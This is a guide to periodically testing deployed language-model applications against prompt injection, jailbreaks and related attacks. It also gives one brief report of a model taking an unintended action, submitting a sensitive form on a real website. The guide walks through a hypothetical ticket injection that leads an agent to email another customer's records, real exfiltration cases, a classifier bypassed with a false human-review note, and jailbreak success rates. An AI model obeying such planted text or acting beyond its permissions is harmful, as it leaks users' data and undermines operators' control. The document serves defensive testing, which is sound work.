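# Periodic security testing of deployed language model applications against prompt injection and related attacks

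## Language model applications and the attacks on them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece (a token) at a time. Companies usually give staff and customers an LLM application, which is a product built around the model with its own instructions, data sources, tools, filters and permissions. Examples include a chatbot that answers questions using a firm's manuals and an assistant that sorts incoming mail. An agent is an LLM application that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code.

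Outsiders can often add text to the model's input, and that text can change what the application does. The main attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the user or the operator (the organisation that runs the application). Operators therefore periodically attack their own applications or hire others to do it.

### How data comes to act as instructions

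When an employee types a question into a company assistant, the application assembles a longer text before sending it to the model. The text begins with the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, which describe the job and its rules. The employee's message follows. If the application has a document store, it also searches for passages that look relevant and adds them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then continues the whole text.

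In an agent, the model's continuation may be a request to use a tool, such as a database lookup for a particular customer number. Ordinary code runs the lookup, appends the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The model receives the operator's rules, the user's request, a stranger's web page and the output of a database as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts and train models to give the operator's part more weight, but that weighting is a learned tendency that nothing enforces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces indirect attacks to this single channel for data and instructions, which lets anyone who controls some of the data try to issue instructions.

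In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no separate slot for values, only a next token to predict, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Training, labelling and filtering make this less likely but do not rule it out. Filters for known phrases are especially weak because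 an attacker can reword the same request endlessly.

A tester can assume that an LLM application is vulnerable to prompt injection, so the test has to measure how often attacks succeed and how much they can reach. A test for SQL injection, by contrast, checks whether the flaw exists.

### Who attacks whom

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the application through the text they type, and the victim is usually the operator. For example, a customer might get a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price the dealer never approved.

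In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model will read later, such as a web page, a PDF or an email, and may never interact with the application. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening tool to approve it. As NIST points out, the person harmed is often the application's user, who only asked for help with a document.

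A jailbreak is a prompt that a user uses to get the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is attacking the developer's restrictions, and any serious harm tends to fall on people outside the conversation.

Published definitions of jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection, according to Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools. NIST classes jailbreaks as a type of direct prompting attack, and adds that an indirect injection can also use jailbreak techniques. The distinction is still useful because many injections ask for nothing that a developer would train a model to refuse. Looking up an account and sending an email are harmless in themselves, so a model that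 refuses every request for weapon instructions could still send a customer's records to a stranger.

### From a ticket to an outgoing email

In a hypothetical example, a company that sells subscriptions online gives its support staff an agent, called the support assistant, that reads customer tickets, looks up account records, sends email and issues refunds. The staff are its users, and customers only write the tickets.

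1. The attacker opens a ticket with a believable billing complaint. Underneath, the attacker adds a paragraph addressed to whatever software handles the ticket. It states that closing the case requires another customer's account details, and it gives an address to send them to.
2. The ticket waits in the queue. Nothing unusual has happened yet.
3. A support worker asks the assistant to clear the morning's tickets. The application joins the operator's instructions, the worker's request and the ticket into one text and passes it to the model.
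4. The model outputs a lookup call for the other customer's account. The code checks that the assistant may look up accounts, which it may, and appends the record to the text.
5. The model outputs a call to the email tool, with the record in the body and the attacker's address as recipient. The code sends the message, and the worker sees a closed ticket.

The attacker stole no password and exploited no bug in the code. The attack could still have failed if the model had not acted on the paragraph. A detector, a separate classifier meant to recognise malicious input or output, might have blocked the ticket. A hard limit, a restriction in ordinary code that applies regardless of the model's output, might have stopped one of the calls.

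Whether the limit helps depends on which call it covers. A rule that the assistant may email only the address on the ticket would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker opened the ticket and could put the receiving address on it. A rule that the assistant may look up only the account of the ticket's author would have stopped it. This second rule follows the principle that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. David C takes this principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

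If the company had put the same assistant behind a customer chat window, the same paragraph typed into that window would count as direct injection.

Researchers have carried out very similar attacks on commercial products. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that tests business software, tested Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's platform for handling support tickets. He created an account that could write tickets but could not read anyone else's, and planted instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent called a second, more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a protected ticket into the attacker's ticket. In other trials Costello sent record contents out by email and gained administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. The attacks worked because the agents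 ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task.

Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was expected behaviour under default settings, not a bug in the AI. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow also said the system was working as designed, and it updated its documentation but left the feature on by default. An assessment that looked only for bugs would therefore have missed this behaviour.

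Salesforce did treat a similar finding as a flaw. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity Labs, a security research group, planted instructions in a public web form that feeds sales enquiries into a customer database. When a company's Agentforce agent later processed the enquiry, it queried account data and leaked it through DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses. This bypassed a Salesforce control on untrusted links. The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August 2026, about two months after Zenity reported it. The fix blocked only one way of leaking data, so any agent that reads outsiders' records, displays links or images, and can query sensitive data may still be vulnerable to similar attacks.

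### The OWASP Top 10 and the other attacks

Most assessments cover more than injection, and many take their checklist from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. The table lists the ten categories in SC Media's order, with the 2025 ranks from Respan's comparison and an example of each category from the support assistant.

| 2026 | 2025 | Category | What it could look like in the support assistant |
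|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A paragraph in a ticket redirects the assistant |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply to one customer contains another's account data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can refund any sum, though its job needs only small refunds |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The company installs a third-party model that someone has tampered with |
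| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone slips a false refund policy into the help documents |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A flood of tickets sets off long, expensive runs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a warranty term and a worker relies on it |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A reply reveals the refund rules in the operator's instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Document search returns files that belong to a different client |
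| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A web page runs code that the assistant wrote into a reply |

An attacker may only have to ask for an application's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, to extract them. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The same approach can extract private text that the application has retrieved. According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover the system prompt and keeping passwords and other secrets out of it.

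Poisoning works more slowly. The attacker alters a document that the application will retrieve later, or puts an instruction into an agent's long-term memory, where it can affect every session that reads it. NIST describes an attack called Phantom that needs only one planted document. In tool misuse, which falls mostly under excessive agency, a manipulated output leads the application to issue a refund or delete a record. Unsafe handling of output is an older web problem that also affects language model applications. If a program displays or executes the model's text without checking it, an attacker who can steer the text can attack that program too. Runaway cost is possible because a short message that costs the sender almost nothing can trigger a great deal of computation that the operator pays for.

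The order of the OWASP list deserves less weight than its contents, because the ranks are weak evidence of how likely each harm is in any one application. For this edition, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners, weighted at three quarters, with a classification of 6,639 real incidents, weighted at one quarter, according to Respan. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but counts would also be low if attackers had so far found easier routes.

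A tester also cannot reach all ten categories through a chat window. Testing for supply chain and poisoning risks requires access to how the company builds the system and supplies its data. Respan sensibly advises reporting any category the testers did not reach as untested rather than passed. It also recommends recording the edition of the list beside each finding, because the code LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption.

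### Four kinds of security test

A conventional penetration test looks for flaws in ordinary software, such as an unpatched server, a weak login or a database open to SQL injection. These flaws mostly behave the same way every time, and a correct repair closes them. A penetration tester could find nothing wrong with the support assistant's servers, and the ticket attack would still work, because the assistant had permission to make every call the attack used.

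A vulnerability assessment of an LLM application aims for coverage. The testers list the harms that matter to the operator and the entry points, which are the channels through which an attacker's text can reach the model. They then run attacks through each channel against the application as deployed, with its filters on. Because the same attack can fail once and succeed on the next try, they repeat each attack and report its success rate. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises setting the minimum coverage in advance and treating gaps in coverage as findings.

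Red-team exercises favor depth over breadth. The team pursues one objective, such as extracting customer records, across sessions and by any route that looks promising. Some routes may involve staff, and OWASP suggests checking whether false urgency or fatigue leads them to approve actions they would normally stop. A successful attack proves that at least one route exists, but a failed exercise is much weaker evidence that none does, because it covers only the routes the team thought to try.

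A model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which researchers use to compare models. HarmBench and JailbreakBench measure how susceptible models are to jailbreaks, while AgentDojo measures how well agents withstand malicious instructions in the data their tools return. These benchmarks don't include the company's tickets, permissions or refund rules.

People use these names loosely. OWASP, for example, places AI security testing under red teaming, and its outline of a penetration test for agents includes prompt injection. A buyer learns more by asking what the testers attacked, through which channels and how many times than by reading the report's title.

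The result of any test becomes outdated as developers update models, operators connect new tools and attackers change their methods. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were already developing indirect injection tools to use against agents by August 2026. NIST describes an evaluation as a measurement at one moment, whose result may change if new attacks appear or the model's capabilities improve, and suggests continuing to evaluate after deployment.

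## Choosing the entry points, attackers and harms to test

Each round of testing starts with an inventory, because tools and data sources added since the last round are new places to attack. OWASP advises listing the agents, the software that passes work between them, the tools, the data sources and every place where outside text comes in. Outside text includes user input, retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. The inventory should also mark trust boundaries, the points where text or requests cross from a less trusted party into a more trusted part of the system.

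The tester also lists the assets an attacker would want and the permissions the application holds. Permissions are easy to get wrong if the tester works only from documentation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that agents often hold access tokens for mail, payment and cloud services, and a token may grant far more access than the tool that uses it needs. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that reads an agent's code and tool configuration and flags risky settings. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which traces sensitive behaviour in an agent's source code and what that behaviour depends on. Such tools may find a forgotten permission, but reading code cannot show whether the model would follow an injected instruction.

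The tester then pairs each entry point with a harm that an attacker could plausibly cause through it. For the support assistant, a first version might look like this:

| Entry point | Who can write there | Tool or asset within reach | Harm to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text | Anyone who opens an account | Account lookup, email | Another customer's record goes to the attacker |
| Ticket attachment | Anyone who opens an account | Refunds | The assistant refunds an order that does not qualify |
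| Name field in the account record | Any customer, in a few dozen characters | Refunds | The assistant skips a step in the refund rules |
| Help documents | Staff with editing rights, or someone using a stolen staff login | Replies to all customers | A false policy or a malicious link reaches many people |
| Request typed by a support worker | Staff | Account lookup | A worker reads records unrelated to any open ticket |
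| Results from the payment provider | The provider, or someone who has broken into it | Refunds | The assistant pays the same refund twice |

Each row can produce several scenarios. A scenario is a single test case with a task, an entry point, an attacker's goal and a rule for deciding success. In a scenario based on the top row, a worker might ask the assistant to clear the morning's tickets, one of which contains an injection. The attacker wants the record of a fictitious customer whom the tester has added to the database, and the attack succeeds if that record appears in an outgoing email.

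With six entry points and five harms, there are 30 pairs to test. Testing each pair ten times at each of three positions in the text takes 900 runs. Testers reduce this number by dropping impossible pairs and focusing most of their effort on the worst harms.

They also have to decide which attackers are realistic. For indirect injection, OWASP ties likelihood to whether an attacker could find the channel, get access to it and alter the data unnoticed. By that standard, the ticket queue is easy to attack, and the help documents are harder because they require a staff login. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule that Gray Swan, an AI security company, used when it tested a model on 85 recorded agent sessions. Every injection location had to be reasonably accessible to any malicious actor and accommodate text of any length.

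Requiring that strangers have access makes sense for most tests, though an operator worried about its own staff would need to relax this. The length requirement is harder to defend outside a model comparison. It would remove the name field from the table, even though a few dozen characters are enough for a short instruction or a pointer to longer text elsewhere in the ticket.

### Why each entry point needs its own test

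Whether an injection succeeds can depend on where the text is placed. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same injected text in 36 kinds of location across coding, tool-use and office tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times more often, on average, when it was in a project's documentation than when it was in a code or data file. The pattern varied between agents. Advanced models acting as attackers could not reliably pick the most effective location, so a tester has little basis for guessing the weakest entry point and testing only that one.

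The study used 30 tasks assembled to take agents through many locations, so the 2.6 figure is unlikely to apply to a helpdesk, but the warning about location probably does. When an injection failed, the agent had usually ignored it without explicitly rejecting it. If an attack fails quietly in an attachment, the assistant may not have recognised it, and the same attack might succeed in the ticket text.

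An attack can also fail because the agent never read it. For the coding tasks, Guo and colleagues ran each task three times without an injection and kept only the files that the agent opened every time. The support assistant needs a similar check. If it opens attachments only when a worker asks, most attacks hidden in attachments will fail, and the low success rate will be no evidence about the model.

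The task and the attacker's goal can matter as much as the location. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares 40 existing scenarios with 40 newly generated variants. Without any added defence, attack success rose from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini. Testing GPT-4o mini on only the original 40 would therefore have found no successful attacks. Both models are old. The two sets can also differ in their tasks, goals and success rules at once, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause of the increase.

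### OWASP's four layers for agents

A list of entry points can leave a tester thinking only about text. OWASP divides the penetration test of an agent into four layers, and two of them consist mostly of ordinary software:

- Model reasoning. The tester tries to redirect the model through prompt injection, to replace its goal or to lead it into deceptive reasoning. In the support assistant, this covers every row of the table.
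- Tool execution. The tester looks for ways to call a tool without authorisation, get round its checks or alter a call's parameters, such as the amount of a refund.
- Infrastructure. This covers the gateway that receives tool calls, the storage of keys and passwords, and the logs. OWASP wants testers to confirm that an agent under attack cannot suppress or change its own logs, since investigators would later rely on them.
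- Communication between agents. The tester alters messages, impersonates an agent or exploits the trust that one agent places in another.

The support assistant has nothing in the last layer as long as it works alone. If the company later adds a billing agent that accepts refund requests from it, an attacker who controls the assistant can send the billing agent instructions through a channel that looks internal. The ServiceNow attack worked similarly, with one agent calling on a more powerful one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose guide to red-teaming agents OWASP recommends, tells teams to test the dependencies between agents as well as isolated model behaviour and whole workflows.

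Layers also need to be tested together, because a flaw that looks harmless in one may become serious when an attacker combines it with a flaw in another. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought that other security measures made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an injection that hijacked the agent, and the full chain worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

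A conventional penetration tester might have filed those two vulnerabilities as unexploitable. A tester who sent only prompts would probably have missed them altogether.

### Testing document search

Applications that use retrieval-augmented generation need extra tests, because a document passes through several steps before any of it reaches the model. Software extracts the text, cuts it into passages and stores them in an index, which the application searches when it receives a question.

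OWASP recommends sending the attack along this whole route. The tester puts the payload in a document and adds it through the same access an attacker would have, such as a wiki edit, an upload to a shared drive or a comment on a ticket. The tester then asks realistic questions and confirms that the search returns the planted passage before checking whether the model acts on it.

Pasting the payload straight into the prompt is quicker than sending it through the application, but it skips the processing steps before the model. If an attacker hides a payload in a PDF as white text on a white background, the text extractor may drop it, the search may not select it, or the model may receive it but not follow it. All three look like a failed attack from outside, but they have different implications for security. For example, an extractor that happens to drop white text could start keeping it after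 a software update.

OWASP suggests planting documents that are less relevant to the question as well as close matches, since systems that combine several search methods can bring up unexpected passages. It also suggests forging a document's author, date or source to see whether the application gives the text more weight. For the support assistant, a tester could upload a false refund policy under the finance director's name.

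Access rights need a different kind of test that bypasses the model. The tester queries the index directly with different users' credentials and compares the results with what those users may open in the original system. Any forbidden passage counts as a failure, even if the model would have declined to repeat it, because the index has already released it to someone without access. A chat test could miss this failure, since a model that refuses to discuss another client's contract may still have the whole contract in its input, where a better-worded request could get it out.

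Old copies are another source of leaks. OWASP advises deleting or restricting a document at its source, then checking that it has also gone from the index and any cache. An attacker might also steal the index itself, so testers with a copy of it can try to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each passage for searching.

### Assuming the model has been hijacked

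OWASP also recommends testing tool permissions independently of the model. This assumed-hijack test needs no injection because it assumes the attacker already controls the model. The tester writes the tool calls that a hijacked model might produce, sends them straight to the gateway (the ordinary code that decides whether to run them), and checks which hard limits still hold.

For the support assistant, the tester would open a session for customer A's ticket and send calls such as these:

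1. Look up the account of customer B.
2. Refund more than the permitted maximum.
3. Refund the same order a second time.
4. Send an email to an address that appears in no customer record.

If the operator has forbidden all four and the gateway still runs one of them, the only protection against it was the model's tendency to follow its instructions. This often happens when a developer has written a rule only in the system prompt.

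The test can expose a design problem as well as a missing check. To block the lookup of customer B, the gateway needs data showing that the current task concerns customer A. If every call arrives with the assistant's general credentials and no link to a ticket, the gateway can't block the lookup until the developers change what the application sends with each call. In the ServiceNow case, a tester could have found out, without writing an injection, what the agents' borrowed privileges allowed.

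*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's guide, extends the assumption to connected systems. Testers use the credentials of a deliberately compromised agent to try to get into those systems, which shows how far the damage could spread. With the support assistant's token, they might try to access the customer database or the payment provider directly, bypassing the gateway and its limits.

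These tests give unusually strong evidence because a correctly written limit blocks a forbidden call every time, however the attacker words the injection. The result should still hold if the model changes, as long as the code and permissions stay the same. But the tests only cover actions that a rule can forbid. Some calls, like the email in the ticket attack, are harmful only because of the call before them, so testers should send sequences as well as single calls. A false statement in an otherwise ordinary reply doesn't violate any permission, and only tests that include the model can show how easily an attacker could cause one.

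### What the attacker knows

Testers also need to settle how much the imagined attacker can see. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- With output only, the attacker can send any text but sees just the final reply.
- With output and scores, the attacker also sees how probable the model considered the possible next tokens. A failed attempt then reveals whether it came close.
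- With full access, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states, and can calculate which changes to the text would push the output in the desired direction.

A customer who attacks the support assistant through a ticket may see even less than the final output, perhaps one email or nothing, but the test should also cover attackers who know more. If the company uses a model whose parameters are public, an attacker can download it and practise with full access. An outsider who sees only the output can often recover the operator's instructions, as NIST's examples of prompt extraction showed.

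Nasr and colleagues follow a long-standing convention in security research and assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. This keeps a defence from appearing stronger than it is because the attacker lacked knowledge or resources.

Developers have found it useful to give testers non-public information about their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers the architecture of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, the detectors it uses to block jailbreaks. Anthropic also gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. Among other things, the testers discovered that a false note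 saying a human had reviewed the content could get past an early classifier entirely. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, agrees that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations.

Anthropic and UK AISI both have an interest in calling their collaboration a success, and neither reports a comparison with testers who knew less. The practical argument for giving testers inside information is still strong. A page of documentation can save a team with two weeks several days of working out which detector it faces. Real attackers have no such deadline, so they can take the time to work this out. The operator of a typical application cannot share the parameters of a model it rents from a vendor, but it can share the system prompt, the tool definitions, the permissions and the detector's scores.

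The main objection is that informed testers may find attacks that an outsider never would. OpenAI makes this point about its own work with UK AISI, whose testers could read the reasoning of the company's monitoring models and had account bans switched off. By the end of the most intensive period, finding an attack that worked against all the safeguards set off many moderation flags, and OpenAI expects that an ordinary attacker would have been banned before finding one. The attack's success therefore shows that the safeguards had a vulnerability, but is weaker evidence of how likely a real attacker would be to find it.

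Operators can get both kinds of information by letting informed testers develop the attack and then repeating it from an ordinary account with monitoring and bans turned on. The finding should record what the testers knew. Bans offer less protection against indirect attacks, where the attacker may need no account or can open a new one for every ticket.

### Production and replicas

OWASP tells testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. They should send attacks to the application's interface rather than directly to the model, so that every filter can act on them. Attacks hidden in data may need a special test interface that sends them along the same route as real untrusted data.

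Testers often get a replica instead, with the same model but a simplified version of everything around it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) shows that this can mislead testers of coding agents. The researchers ran the same model on the same malicious software project in Claude Code and Copilot CLI, and switching products reversed the outcome. In one attack, Claude Code did better because it paused before running commands, which gave the model a chance to act on the warning signs it had detected. In a variant, Copilot CLI did better because its prompt included security instructions. A test on a replica that left out either product's safeguard would not have measured the product customers use.

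*Trojan Horse* (2026) attributes more of an agent's security to the model and finds that the surrounding software only adjusts it. That disagreement matters to a developer deciding where to spend money, but less to a tester, who has to keep both the model and the software the same. *Trojan Horse* also reports that malicious projects that had worked on one agent succeeded far less often when replayed on another than attacks aimed at that second agent directly. Even so, the replayed attacks succeeded 59% of the time when the goal was to steal data and 36% when it was to plant a backdoor. An attack developed on a replica is therefore worth trying in production, but its failure there would be weak evidence of safety.

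Replicas also hide configuration mistakes. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's products end to end, it found settings that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Every component could have passed its own test despite these settings. The support assistant might have a similar problem if the detector reads the ticket text but the production system lets attachments bypass the detector.

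Tests in production can have real effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A reasonable compromise is to test a copy built from the production configuration, with fictitious customers, a mailbox that captures outgoing messages and a payment system that moves no money. The testers list every substitution and repeat the most important scenarios in production on test accounts. Before attacking, they should confirm that the controls work in normal use, as OWASP advises. If the copy's refund limit was never switched on, testers learn little about the real system from a successful refund attack there.

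### Deciding what counts as covered

Without a minimum agreed in advance, testers may be tempted to stop once the easy channels look safe. OWASP's criteria for coverage include the layers tested, the depth of testing in each and the number of attack texts. For retrieval, the criteria also include the document sources, search configurations and access boundaries. OWASP also wants separate tests of single messages and long conversations, because an application that resists an attack in one message may fail after ten messages.

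The coverage record can be short as long as it is specific. For the support assistant, the team might record that it ran twelve scenarios through PDF attachments, ten times each, and none through images or spreadsheets. It might also record that it did not test responses from the payment provider, because the provider's test system returns only fixed answers.

The findings should list both gaps alongside the successful attacks and name a person responsible for each gap. That person can arrange a test, close the channel or accept the risk in writing. If the company has no business reason to let the assistant read spreadsheets, closing the channel may take less work than testing it.

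## Replaying known attacks

Once the scenarios are settled, testers usually start with a static attack set, a list of attacks written before the test and replayed unchanged or with mechanical variations. A program sends each attack, checks what the application did and logs the result, so a scan can run unattended overnight. OWASP's procedure for this is easiest to follow with a single example, the support ticket that asks for another customer's record.

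### Preparing the scan

The testers collect attacks from public repositories or from the library that comes with a scanning tool. OWASP says the collection should cover the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking and hiding a request in an encoding. They then set aside any attack whose success the operator would tolerate. For the support assistant, they might drop prompts that produce rude jokes, since only staff would see the jokes, but keep the prompts on file in case the company later opens the assistant to customers.

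Suppose the collection includes a hidden instruction that makes a summarising tool print a set phrase. The published version would show only that the assistant can be diverted from its task. The testers rewrite it to request the record of a fictitious customer, B, and include an email address they control. OWASP describes this tailoring as creative work that requires an understanding of the application. Tailoring is also the easiest step to skip, because a scan will run without it.

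Each attack also needs a detection rule. In OWASP's simplest example, the attacker asks a chatbot for somebody's phone number, and the rule flags any series of digits in the reply. It would also flag an order number. OWASP's other example is a support ticket with an injection in white text that asks for a database password. Its rule flags a call to the password tool followed by any tool call that sends data outside. When an attack tries to trigger an action, OWASP finds that checking for the action usually works better than searching the model's reply.

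For the ticket attack, the testers give customer B a made-up phone number that appears nowhere else. The scan records a successful attack if the assistant looks up B's account and then emails that number to the testers' address. It logs a lookup without an email separately, because the assistant still followed some of the attacker's instructions. Checking only for the phone number would miss an email that gave only B's name and street, so the testers put a distinctive value in every field. Some harms, such as a false statement about a warranty, leave no string to search for, so a person or another model has to judge them.

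The program then delivers the attack by opening two tickets the way a customer would, one with the paragraph in the body and the other with it in a PDF attachment. A routine request to clear the queue starts the run.

### Mechanical variations and repeats

A model or detector may recognise the published wording, so the scan also sends altered copies. A script can replace words with synonyms, change the formatting or encode part of the text in Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. These changes do not depend on how the assistant responded to earlier copies.

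OWASP describes this step as essentially a test of the detectors. A detector offers little protection if it blocks the plain ticket but misses the Base64 version, because free tools can do the encoding. OWASP also sees little value in an application's resistance to variations, which mainly rules out embarrassment caused by users who are just playing around. Where an attack could do severe harm, OWASP expects the application to withstand determined attackers.

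Adding transformations to an attack prompt doesn't always make the attack stronger. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) allowed only one encoding or similar transformation per prompt, because chains of them tend to produce text that the model can't parse. A scan that chains several may therefore record attacks that failed for reasons unrelated to the application's defences.

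Testers also have to run each version several times because results vary. With the original wording, four variations, two delivery routes and ten repeats, this one attack takes 100 runs. The program should restore the test copy after each run so that old tickets and sent mail do not affect the next one.

Before trusting the results, testers should make the forbidden lookup and send the email by hand to confirm that the detection rule fires. They should also send ordinary tickets through the assistant (OWASP calls this positive testing). If the connection is down or a detector blocks every ticket, no attack will succeed and the scan will show no problems.

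### What the open tools do

garak, a free command-line scanner hosted by NVIDIA, is built around a large library of attacks. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts aimed at a particular weakness. Separate modules encode, paraphrase or translate the prompts, and detectors check the replies, mostly with keywords or a classifier. The scanner can connect to a bare model or to a complete application. By default it collects five replies per prompt, which is few for a rare failure: an attack that works one time in ten will fail five times in a row more often than not.

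One group of probes in garak simulates indirect injection. Each probe is a single prompt containing a request to summarise, a harmless document such as a set of facts about the Eiffel Tower, and a planted instruction to output a certain phrase. The attack counts as successful if the phrase appears in the reply. This is a useful test of whether a model obeys instructions inside pasted text, but the document never passes through a ticket queue or text extractor, and the attack does not require the model to use a tool. The support assistant could pass every probe and still email customer B's record to a stranger. It could also fail one by quoting the planted phrase in a warning to the support worker.

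Promptfoo, another open-source tool, uses the tester's description of what the application is for to guide the attacks it writes, as Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* explains. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes the rest of the process. AI models generate inputs for each chosen weakness, such as the exposure of personal data, and the tool delivers them by methods that range from simple encodings to long conversations. A language model then grades the replies. The tool can also run adaptive attacks, in which it follows each failed attempt with a new one based on the earlier exchange, until an attack works or it reaches a set limit.

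Promptfoo can test web-browsing agents by placing the attack in a web page and changing both the page and the position of the attack text on each turn. Its developers argue that most indirect injection tests insert text at a point the tester already controls, so they miss cases where an agent ends up on a hostile site while browsing.

Generated attacks are likely to suit the support assistant better than attacks about the Eiffel Tower, but they make comparison harder. If the tool writes new attacks for every scan, a change in the success rate may come from the attacks rather than the assistant. To compare two releases, testers should save the first batch of attacks and replay it.

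PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, provides components that testers combine in Python to send prompts, transform them and score replies. This takes more work than running a ready-made scan, but it suits an unusual application with its own tools and criteria for a successful attack.

Readers learn little about a test from the tool's name alone. garak, for example, includes adaptive probes as well as old prompts, so "we ran garak" could mean a replay of those prompts or attacks that are much harder to withstand. A report should list the modules, version and settings used.

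A company should also avoid relying on a summary score. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but the probes share no common scale, so pass rates of 90% on one and 70% on another do not show which weakness is worse. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes a way to reduce a run to one number between 1.0 and 5.0, but warns that relying on that number instead of the full report is a security risk. The developers also expect that an unchanged target will probably score worse on newer versions of the scanner. If a company updates its scanner and its model in the same week and the score drops, it can run the old scanner version on the new model to find out which update caused the drop.

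The log from garak is more useful than the score because it records every prompt and reply with the evaluation. Another tester can use it to check whether a hit was real and whether a pass came from a refusal, an error or an empty reply.

### How well known attacks still work

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of jailbreak:

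- Static obfuscation applies one of six fixed treatments, such as Base64, a cipher, splitting the request into pieces or a stock role-play.
- Persuasion rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority or presenting it as a hypothetical.
- Iterative refinement has an attacking model read the target's refusal and rewrite the prompt, for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams.
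- Tree search has an attacking model develop several prompts at once, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest, to a depth of three steps.

An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
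| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Static obfuscation had almost stopped working. Nearly 47,000 attempts on each model produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. The two iterative methods accounted for 1,000 of the 1,315 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 570 of the 620 against Fable 5.

Fable 5.1 is an exception. Tree search produced 685 of its 1,282 harmful answers, and one-shot persuasion produced the other 597. The persuasion prompts used no feedback from the model, so a tester could save and replay them as a static set. These results show that disguising a request with encodings or stock templates has nearly stopped working, while giving a plausible reason for the request still works some of the time.

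Fresh wording may also explain some of tree search's successes. About half of its successes against both Fable models came at the first step, which normally runs before the attacking model has seen any reply. Many of these successes therefore probably needed no adaptation, although Franco attributes the remaining weakness mainly to attacks that adapt to refusals.

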